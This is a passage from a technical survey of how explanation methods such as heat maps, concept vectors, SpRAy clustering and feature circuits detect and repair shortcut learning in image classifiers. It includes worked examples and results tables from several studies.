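Participants rejected the classifiers with other faults more firmly (the medians for the one trained on wrong labels were 1, 2 and 1), mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers note that participants may have relied on the labels because they know something about dogs, and that testers in an unfamiliar field might pay more attention to the maps. But a classifier with a shortcut often predicts the right label, and then people who judge by the labels have no reason to reject it.

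### When nobody knows what to look for

In the bird-and-dog experiment, the researchers knew the fault was in the background and scored the maps accordingly. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the person looking at the explanation does not know the fault in advance.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, which show a child's stage of bone development, on X-rays of knees and on photographs of dogs. In the images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, they inserted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then measured how strongly each network f relied on the signal for that class, j:

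score = P( f(x with the signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

The researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to class j. They added the signal and measured the percentage that the network then assigned to class j. They called a network spurious if this score exceeded 85%. In a normal network, it was below 10% for every class and all three signals. The score is computed by editing images, without using an explanation method.

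The researchers made three comparisons between heat maps from spurious and normal networks, again measuring structural similarity. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four methods (input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | What it compares | Tag | Blur |
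|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious network's map of an image with the signal, and a map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks' maps of images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high value is good for the first measure and bad for the other two. The maps located the tag fairly well but not the blur, even though the researchers knew where the blur was. This result calls for some caution because another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for a network that relied on blur, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even if a map marked the blurred background perfectly, a viewer could not tell from it that the blur was what mattered.

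False alarms are a serious problem for the visible tag as well. The researchers compared the normal networks' maps with a map that marks only the tag. On the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, although these networks did not use the tag, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the spurious networks. With the input gradient, the normal network's map resembled the tag-only map slightly more than the spurious network's map did (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag in a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation scored best at finding the tag but also had the most false alarms, which fits its failure in the randomisation check. A method that barely depends on the higher layers may highlight a conspicuous tag whatever the network has learned.

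The cause-for-concern measure represents someone who has only images without the signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a person would not notice the fault, but their figures support this less directly than they suggest. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. But two normal networks that start from different random weights can also produce different maps, and the paper doesn't report how similar those are. A practitioner also has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

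The other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. The researchers computed concept-vector scores for the tag, the stripe and the blur, and for parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect. When someone tested for the planted faults, the scores revealed the tag and the stripe with fewer false alarms than heat maps, but detected the blur less reliably. The scores for the parts of the hand didn't differ detectably between spurious and normal networks, so testing only medically sensible concepts would have missed the fault. One way round this is to have a program cut images into segments and treat those as candidate concepts, but this method isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

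Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affect the network's output for a given test image. If the test image had a tag, the top of the list contained more tagged images for a spurious network, but someone first had to choose a tagged image and notice what the listed images had in common. A common quality measure, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class, improved when the network relied on a shortcut, so a person who trusted it would have had more confidence in the faulty network.

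The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 as before, and the table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
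| Concept-vector scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept-vector scores rejected the spurious classifier. Without a warning, heat maps still lowered the median from 4 to 3, but a 3 means the person is undecided, and auditors need to reach a decision.

### Can a program see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some explanations may be effective. They objected that the similarity measures have different units for different kinds of explanation, and no clear zero. In a test with artificial heat maps, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection and ideal maps scored 1.000. The high score for noise seems odd, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images. It probably depends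 on how strong the noise is, but it does show that a known-signal detection score means little without a baseline.

For the replacement, Cardozo and colleagues took each planted signal and trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a second classifier, here called the detector, on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The detector's accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5. In theory, the detector's loss should indicate how far apart the two sets of explanations are in bits of information, but the detectors were not accurate enough for that, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

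The tests used two sets of computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted signal. Heat maps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on the first set and 0.99 to 1.00 on the second. Across both sets, training-point ranking scored 0.68 to 0.89 and a concept-based method scored 0.57 to 0.74. On the second set, the detector was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of images that had no planted signal and belonged to other classes. On the first set, it was only 59% to 69% accurate with such images.

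These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the earlier user study was about what people can see, and Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see the information in question. The weak similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 suggest that a program might have found differences in the X-ray heat maps too.

The detector also had an advantage that an auditor lacks, because it learned from 140 networks labelled as faulty or sound, and every faulty one had the same fault. To build such a detector for hospital tags, an auditor would first have to suspect that the tags were a shortcut, and it would then be simpler to paste tags onto images and count how many labels changed. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each signal and did not test whether one trained on stripes would recognise a network that relied on noise. The detectors' accuracy was close to 100% on unaffected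 images, so they may have picked up some general trace of training on altered images, which may not reveal what the shortcut is. A detector that worked across many kinds of shortcut would be valuable to auditors, but this experiment does not provide one.

### Checking the map before using it as evidence

The choice of method can matter more than either of these debates suggests. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested heat maps on classifiers of silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips. Each image shows which chips on a wafer are defective, and the classifier names the pattern they form, such as a ring or a scratch.

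The researchers checked faithfulness by deletion. A program sets pixels to zero from the hottest on the map to the coolest, recording the probability of the predicted class as it goes. If the hottest pixels are the ones that matter, the probability falls early and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test does the reverse, adding the hottest pixels first to an empty image, so a large area is better.

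The researchers paired each network with a method that seemed to suit it. They used Grad-CAM for the two convolutional networks. The third network, the vision transformer, divides an image into patches and uses learned attention weights to control how information flows between them. For this network they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers to estimate each patch's contribution. The fourth network, Swin, is also a transformer, but it keeps its information in grids as a convolutional network does, so they used Grad-CAM. The table gives the deletion scores for one training run of each network, and lower scores are better.

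| Network and heat map | Heat-map order | Random order | Heat-map order, blurring instead of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 (convolutional), Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional), Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 |

On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM ranked pixels no better than random order. Its maps looked smooth and plausible, but for ResNet18 they showed nearly the same blob in the same corner for every type of defect. The vision transformer's advantage came from the explanation method used with it, since Grad-CAM on that network scored 0.492 (lower is better), no better than random order. RISE, a slower method that covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and records the network's output each time, scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on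 all four networks. The networks therefore did rely on particular pixels that Grad-CAM failed to find.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the method should match the way a network carries spatial information to its output, and recommend Grad-CAM for networks that keep grids. The wafer results support only part of this. Grad-CAM was wrong for the vision transformer, but it barely beat random order on Swin and did not beat it on the convolutional networks. A second dataset, photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects, supports the conclusion better. On those photographs, Grad-CAM outperformed RISE on all three networks with grids, while RISE did better on the vision transformer. That comparison used a single training run per network.

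When the researchers blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the vision transformer lost its lead and ResNet18 scored best (last column of the wafer table). Blurring may leave part of a defect visible, while zeros may create wafers unlike any the network has seen. A deletion score therefore applies only to a particular combination of network, explanation method and way of removing pixels.

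In the photographs of manufactured goods, the vision transformer's maps overlapped most with the real defects but had the worst deletion score (0.770) of the methods matched to each network. An auditor who checked only whether the maps marked the defects would have preferred the maps that were least faithful to their network.

Jia and colleagues propose a workflow for treating a heat map as audit evidence, which comes down to six steps:

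1. Decide what the map is for, such as auditing the model or helping an operator find a defect.
2. Measure how well the classifier performs.
3. Choose a method that suits the structure of the network.
4. Run deletion and insertion tests.
5. Compare the scores with random order and with RISE, and repeat the test with another way of removing pixels.
6. If the map fails, find out why before deciding on any restricted use.

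An auditor still has to decide how much better than random order a map must perform. The workflow also doesn't test whether the classifier should be using the pixels it uses, so a faithful map of the bird classifier would mark the cactus and pass every test.

### With a suspicion and without one

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can use a heat map for a quick first check. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the tag and computing the map for the class that the tag accompanies, since a map for another class may not show it. If the map highlights the tag, the developer should still paint the tag out or add it to other images, because the map may be a false alarm. If the map doesn't highlight the tag, the same edit is worth trying when the method has not passed a faithfulness check on that network. A developer with no suspicion may also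 get an idea from a map, as some participants in the bird study did, and following up a wrong idea often takes little effort.

An auditor who doesn't already suspect a shortcut must first come across an image that contains it. Idahl and colleagues criticise studies that show participants only faulty cases, because this assumes that someone has already found them. In their example, they removed all negative film reviews containing the word "movie" from the training data of a text classifier. Its accuracy on test reviews with that word fell to 47.5%, no better than chance, but fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained it. A small sample of explanations could easily miss the fault, as could a quick look at 20 random heat maps. Programs that group similar heat maps may make rare cases easier to find, but the auditor must still recognise the fault, and a blurred background is easy to overlook.

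Sensible-looking heat maps are therefore poor grounds for approving a classifier. An auditor needs to know how often a classifier with an unknown shortcut would produce maps that look equally sensible, and nobody knows that error rate.

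## Finding and removing a shortcut in a horse classifier

For years researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of twenty kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a small copyright tag near the bottom edge, and apparently nobody noticed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues came across the tag when they computed heat maps for a classifier that had learned to rely on it (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019).

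The classifier was a Fisher vector model, a type that neural networks have largely replaced. It divides a picture into areas, summarises the patterns of light and dark in each area as a list of numbers, and gives every number a learned weight. Its average precision for horses, which measures how well it ranks pictures with horses above those without, was 80.45 out of 100. A neural network scored 81.60, and the difference was not statistically significant.

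The network's heat maps highlighted horses and riders, while the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. The network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network was protected by its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger collection with many animals. The Fisher vector model learned only from the small collection, and its separate numbers for each area made it easy to pick up a mark that is always in the same place.

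### From single heat maps to a whole class

The heat maps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Unlike the input gradient, relevance propagation divides up the output itself. It starts with the logit and works backwards through the layers. Each unit j has a relevance Rⱼ and passes it back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

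Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and the sum over k covers all the units that feed j. Suppose hidden units A and B contribute 4 and 1 to a logit of 5, so their relevances are 4 and 1. Two pixels contribute 3 and 1 to A, and equal amounts to B. The first pixel then receives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the second 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which again add up to 5.

A person can't look through such maps for thousands of images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them:

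1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, here 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Divide the maps into clusters that have many links inside and few links between them.
5. Have a person look at examples from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The number of zero eigenvalues of L = D − W equals the number of completely separate clusters. For example, if four maps link only to each other and two others link only to each other, L has two zero eigenvalues. Real clusters usually have a few stray links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger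 values.

For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, SpRAy produced four clusters. In one, the heat maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. The other two contained pictures with the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves, or the neural network's heat maps, produced only one connected cluster. The four clusters therefore reflected how the Fisher vector model worked, not just differences between the photographs.

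A single heat map can show that the tag mattered for one picture. The clusters show that the model recognises horses in a different way in a subset of the pictures, and a developer can count how many pictures that subset contains. They also revealed that the model uses the hurdles, another feature that isn't part of a horse.

SpRAy found a shortcut in the neural network too. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all twenty classes by eye without noticing this. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

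SpRAy can still miss a shortcut. It separates images that the classifier treats differently, so if the classifier uses a shortcut on every image of a class, SpRAy might produce a single cluster and no warning. A developer should look at the maps even when there is only one cluster.

### What each repair requires

The simplest repair is to delete the tagged pictures and retrain. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out that deleting the pictures also throws away everything useful in them, and that retraining a large model can be very expensive. In the horse case, the developer would lose a fifth of the horse pictures.

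Anders and colleagues instead propose that the developer use SpRAy to find the shortcut, compute a concept vector for it from SpRAy's cluster of tagged pictures, and use that vector to suppress it. They are sceptical of an alternative that penalises a network during training for heat in the wrong part of the image. Other researchers had shown that a network can be manipulated to produce almost any heat map while its predictions stay the same, so a network may still rely on the shortcut even if its heat map doesn't show it.

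Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five repair methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Several use group labels, which record both an image's class and whether it contains the shortcut. If the task were to tell horses from cars, the four groups would be tagged horses, untagged horses, tagged cars and untagged cars.

| Method | What the developer must supply | What the method changes |
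|---|---|---|
| Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation (Group DRO) | A group label for every training and validation image | All the network's weights |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Equal numbers of images from every group | The last layer |
| Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) | Images of one class with and without the shortcut | The activations at one layer |
| Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) | The same | The weights, through a penalty |
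| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | An image generator and a teacher who can label altered images | The training images, then the last layer |

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group with 1% of the images has little effect. Group DRO puts more emphasis on the groups with the largest errors. It also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, because a large network can otherwise memorise the few images in a small group and still use the shortcut for the rest. DFR retrains only the last layer, using a balanced set of images. This assumes that the earlier layers already compute valid features and that the only problem is that the last layer relies too heavily on the shortcut. Neither method works if a group is empty, and PASCAL VOC may well contain no tagged cars.

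P-ClArC inserts a step after one of the network's layers:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here a is the list of activations for an image, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, I is the identity matrix, and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. The formula replaces the part of a that lies along v with the corresponding part of z and leaves the rest of a unchanged.

An invented network with two activations shows how this works. The first activation rises with horse-like shapes and the second with the tag. The logit for "horse" is a₁ + a₂ − 3, and the network classifies an image as a horse when the logit is above 0. Untagged horses have average activations z = (4, 1). A car with a tag has activations (0.5, 6) and a logit of 3.5, so the network misclassifies it as a horse. With v = (0, 1), the projection changes the activations to (0.5, 1) and the logit to −1.5, so the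 network no longer classifies the car as a horse.

But suppose the developer computed the vector from a few unrepresentative pictures and got v = (0.6, 0.8), which mixes the tag with horse-like shapes. An untagged car has activations (0.5, 1) and a logit of −1.5, so the network originally classified it correctly. The projection moves the activations to (1.76, 2.68) and raises the logit to 1.44, so the network now misclassifies the car as a horse. P-ClArC applies to every image, including those without the shortcut, so an inaccurate vector can create new errors.

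RR-ClArC uses the same vector but retrains the network to ignore it. The training procedure minimises

L = L_class + λ(∇ₐf(a) · v)²

where L_class is the ordinary classification error, f(a) is the output computed from the activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets measures how fast the output changes as the activations move along v. In the invented network the gradient is (1, 1), so with v = (0, 1) the penalty is λ. A network that ignored the tag would have the gradient (1, 0) and no penalty.

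CFKD uses counterfactual images. Given a picture of a car, a generator searches for a small, realistic change, such as adding a tag, that makes the classifier label the picture "horse". A teacher, normally a human expert, then labels the altered picture. If the teacher labels it a car, the developer adds it to the training data with that label. After many such additions, the tag no longer predicts horses. If the generator has instead turned the car into a horse, the teacher labels it a horse and the developer discards the picture. CFKD needs no group labels, and its inventors reported that it works even when some groups are empty.

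### How well the repairs worked

Delzer and Bender tested the methods where shortcuts are hardest to remove, with few images and a very strong correlation. They used five datasets:

- **Squares**, computer-drawn images in which the classifier must tell whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut;
- **CelebA Smiling**, photographs of celebrities, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut;
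- **CelebA Blond**, photographs from the same collection, with gender as the shortcut for hair colour;
- **Camelyon17**, microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, with the colour cast of two hospitals' images as the shortcut;
- **Follicles**, microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with the size of the follicle as the shortcut.

For each of the first four datasets, they made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut was present in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. This left two minority groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was present in half of one class and 2% of the other, leaving one minority group of the same size. They used the 1,507 follicle images unchanged, in which the smallest group had 117 images.

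They trained one ResNet-18 network on each version. The network trained on symmetric Camelyon17 labelled 99% of the validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of a test set in which all four groups were the same size, because it had learned to tell the hospitals apart.

The table shows test accuracy, averaged over the four groups, when the researchers gave the methods the true group labels. CFKD did not need these labels.

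| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
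| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The three methods based on explanations (CFKD, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC) generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was best on six of the nine versions. However, the averages don't show some poor results that an auditor would also need to see. After repair with CFKD, accuracy on the worst group was 51.2% for symmetric Smiling and 52.1% for symmetric Blond, about what guessing would give. On asymmetric Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

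The comparison also favoured CFKD because its teacher was a second network that the researchers had trained on a balanced version of the data. This gave CFKD knowledge that the other methods lacked. A human expert might provide the same knowledge, but would have to label thousands of altered images. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so the test was not fully independent.

DFR and Group DRO started at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images that the network hasn't seen, but there were none to spare. In most cases the network already labelled all 32 of DFR's balanced training images correctly, which left DFR almost no errors to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network still made mistakes on them, it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. Both methods have done well elsewhere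 with hundreds of images in each minority group.

### When the developer has to find the groups

A developer who has the true group labels in effect already knows the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender ran a more realistic test by repeating the experiment with group labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The labels were almost perfect on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy put in the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark belonged there. Delzer and Bender got no usable labels on CelebA Blond, where the shortcut was gender.

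Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been discoveries of unlabelled shortcuts. On Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, and on CelebA Blond it often grouped people by the colour of the background. In both cases the feature seemed correlated with the class, so the network may have been using it. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no labels for those features.

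The labels also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heat maps as points and outlined the clusters by hand, trying different layers and settings until the clusters made sense. They already knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results. The quality of the clusters seemed to depend on whether the heat maps were consistent within a group and different between groups. Heat maps that were easy for a person to read did not reliably give better clusters.

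Choosing among the repaired networks was just as difficult. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. But each minority group usually had only two validation images. If there were two such groups and 100 candidate networks guessed at random on minority images, each network would have a one in sixteen chance of getting all four images right, so about six would score perfectly on them.

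Something like this seems to have happened on Follicles with SpRAy labels, where choosing an RR-ClArC network by validation accuracy worked no better than choosing one at random. The chosen network's test accuracy was 68.8%, worse than with no repair. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy labels but only 79.6% with the true ones. Slightly wrong labels can't really be better than correct ones, so the seven-point difference was probably mostly luck. A developer in this position may gain more from collecting another fifty images of the rare combinations than from trying another repair method, because the new images would help both to repair the network and to check the result.

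### Explanations that don't say what to change

A correct explanation may still not show a developer how to fix the classifier. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that explanations can be faithful but too coarse to be useful. For example, a heat map that highlights a follicle doesn't show whether the network relies on the number of cell layers around it, which is the valid criterion, or on its size.

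The right repair also depends on the kind of feature. If a network uses the blue strips around aeroplanes, a developer can fill that space differently. If it uses the copyright tag, the developer can crop the tag out or paste it onto other pictures. A developer can't crop out the size of a follicle, so they have to find or generate large follicles at the early stage and small ones at the later stage, and a heat map doesn't help with that.

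In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them. They call work actionable if it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability research. They rate it on how exactly it specifies the action (concreteness) and on the evidence that the action works (validation). Their example of an explanation that doesn't help a developer is "layers 7 and 9 interact together". By this standard, the finding about the copyright tag does well on concreteness, and the study by Delzer and Bender provides the kind of validation that is often missing.

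Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that the field has many methods but too little evidence of their use. In their survey, 38.2% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work, although 76.5% found them at least moderately helpful. Of the research papers they analysed, 76% discussed or demonstrated a practical use, but only 11% included a user study. They propose settling goals and tests first, whereas Orgad and colleagues emphasise trying the action and measuring its effect, and argue that a successful action is also evidence that the explanation describes the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

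The RR-ClArC results are a reason to be careful with that argument. If luck in choosing a network can add seven points, one successful repair is weak evidence that the explanation behind it was right. Orgad and colleagues do ask for more in their checklist, where an action must beat standard alternatives, work across different settings and random starting points, and leave the model's other abilities intact. Delzer and Bender compared several alternatives, but they repaired only one trained network for each version of their data, so nobody knows how much the rankings would change with another network.

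## Reading features and circuits inside ImageNet classifiers

Freight cars often have graffiti on their sides, and many classifiers trained on ImageNet will label a photograph of a graffiti-covered wall "freight car". The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, compared with twenty in PASCAL VOC, so checking heat maps class by class takes far more work. Three groups of researchers found the graffiti shortcut by examining the network's internals, each using a different method.

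### Splitting the last layer into components

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for harmful shortcuts, meaning features that are enough on their own to make the classifier choose a class when the object is absent. For example, graffiti is harmful if the classifier labels a picture of a graffiti-covered wall "freight car" when there is no train in it.

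They started from the last layer before the logits, which has 2,048 neurons in the network they used, a ResNet50. The logit for "freight car" is a weighted sum of those neurons' activations plus a constant b. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives a list of 2,048 contributions, ψ(x), for an image x. The researchers computed this list for every training image of a freight car and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the lists vary most. Such a direction can pick out a subgroup of the images, such as the cars with graffiti. The logit then splits into one part for each direction:

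f(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · vₗ)

ψ̄ is the average list of contributions for the class. In an invented example, a layer has only two neurons, with average contributions of (2, 2), b = 0 and a graffiti direction of (0.6, 0.8). A painted wall has contributions of (5, 6), which differ from the average by (3, 4). The dot product of this difference and the direction is 5, and the direction's entries add up to 1.4, so α is 5 × 1.4 = 7. Graffiti therefore supplies 7 of the 11 points in the wall's logit.

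To find out what a direction stood for, the researchers looked at the five training images with the highest α and their Grad-CAM maps. They also generated a picture by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise α. If the picture showed graffiti but no freight car, and the classifier still labelled it a freight car with high confidence, graffiti alone was probably enough to produce that label. Generating pictures this way works only with an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist tiny pixel changes. The procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

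One person went through ten directions for each class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious directions remained across 233 classes.

The researchers then sorted nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by their α for graffiti. Near the top, they found 179 photographs with no freight car that the robust network and three ordinary networks all labelled "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the error more to the training images than to the training of any one network, because networks of different designs made the same mistake.

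Their correction, SpuFix, subtracts the spurious part of the logit when it is positive:

f_SpuFix(x) = f(x) − Σ over spurious l of max(αₗ(x), 0)

For the painted wall, the logit falls from 11 to 4. SpuFix requires no retraining or new labels. To transfer it to another network, the program searches that network's last layer for the direction that varies most closely with α across the freight-car images.

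To measure the effect, the researchers collected Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, all showing the shortcut without the object. They score each class by AUC. For freight cars, this is the chance that a random photograph of a real freight car gets a higher "freight car" probability than a random photograph of graffiti, so a classifier that ignores graffiti should score 1. SpuFix raised the robust network's average AUC over the 100 classes from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The gain was much smaller on most ordinary networks, with one vision transformer going from 0.850 to 0.859.

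A classifier can have a high AUC and still make constant errors. If it gave every graffiti wall a "freight car" probability of 0.90 and every real freight car 0.95, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but it would mislabel every wall. Similarly, one strong network had an AUC of 0.93 on the class "quill", for which the shortcut is handwriting, but labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as quills. An auditor would want both figures. The second is not the error rate for handwriting in general, because the dataset includes only photographs that at least two of four test networks had already mislabelled.

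### The circuit for one photograph

SpuFix operates on the last layer, so it doesn't show how a network detects graffiti from pixels or how graffiti leads it to predict "freight car". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the path from pixels to prediction through a whole vision transformer.

A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the image, and every layer adds its results to these lists. Researchers call the running lists the residual stream. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list x as a sum of a few features:

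z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first matrix, W_enc, computes an activation for each of thousands of candidate features. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the second matrix, W_dec, is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is b plus k directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts both matrices and b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. People then name each feature by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

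The researchers trained autoencoders for the layers of three vision transformers and named 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 non-expert students found the features easier to interpret than single neurons at every layer. Features in early layers were mostly colours, lines and textures, while those in later layers were more often objects and their parts.

A circuit links features in neighbouring layers. The researchers estimated the importance of a link from feature u to feature d as

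I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′)

where m is the logit for the class minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose a graffiti feature has an activation of 6 and a median of 0. If each extra unit of it raises a later "freight car" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature raises m by 0.8, the link has an importance of 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4.

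The program first selects the most important features in the last layer. It then selects the features in the layer before that have the strongest links to those, and repeats this step back to the first layer. It averages over all the patches, which keeps the circuit small enough to read but discards where in the photograph each feature occurred.

For a photograph of a freight car with graffiti, the researchers kept three features per layer. The "freight car" feature in the last layer drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels in the layer before it. Unlike a heat map, the circuit distinguishes the paint from the container underneath.

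The researchers then switched off the graffiti feature and one shortcut feature in each of six other classes, such as the bird feeder for "hummingbird" and the water jet for "fireboat".

| | Accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| Shortcut features switched off | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

Switching off one feature per class achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, even though the researchers found each feature from a single photograph, while SpuFix uses all of a class's training images. The AUC appears to be an average over the seven classes, so the effect for graffiti alone is unknown.

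The researchers took seven classes whose shortcuts Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported, chose photographs that contained them, and picked out the matching feature by hand, so they were not searching for unknown shortcuts. To test the circuits' faithfulness, they kept the features in a circuit, set all the others to their median, and measured how much of m remained. On average, 94.1% remained, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features and 61.4% for circuits made of neurons. These averages cover circuits of many sizes, including ones that contain every feature, so a circuit with three features per layer may preserve much less.

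### Flagging a shortcut without labels for it

A circuit for one photograph does not show whether graffiti matters for the class as a whole. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, replaced the autoencoders with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the numbers it receives, while a transcoder takes the input of a layer's multilayer perceptron, the block that processes each patch separately, and uses sparse features to predict the block's output. In the cross-layer version that Chen and colleagues used, a feature can also help predict the outputs of later layers.

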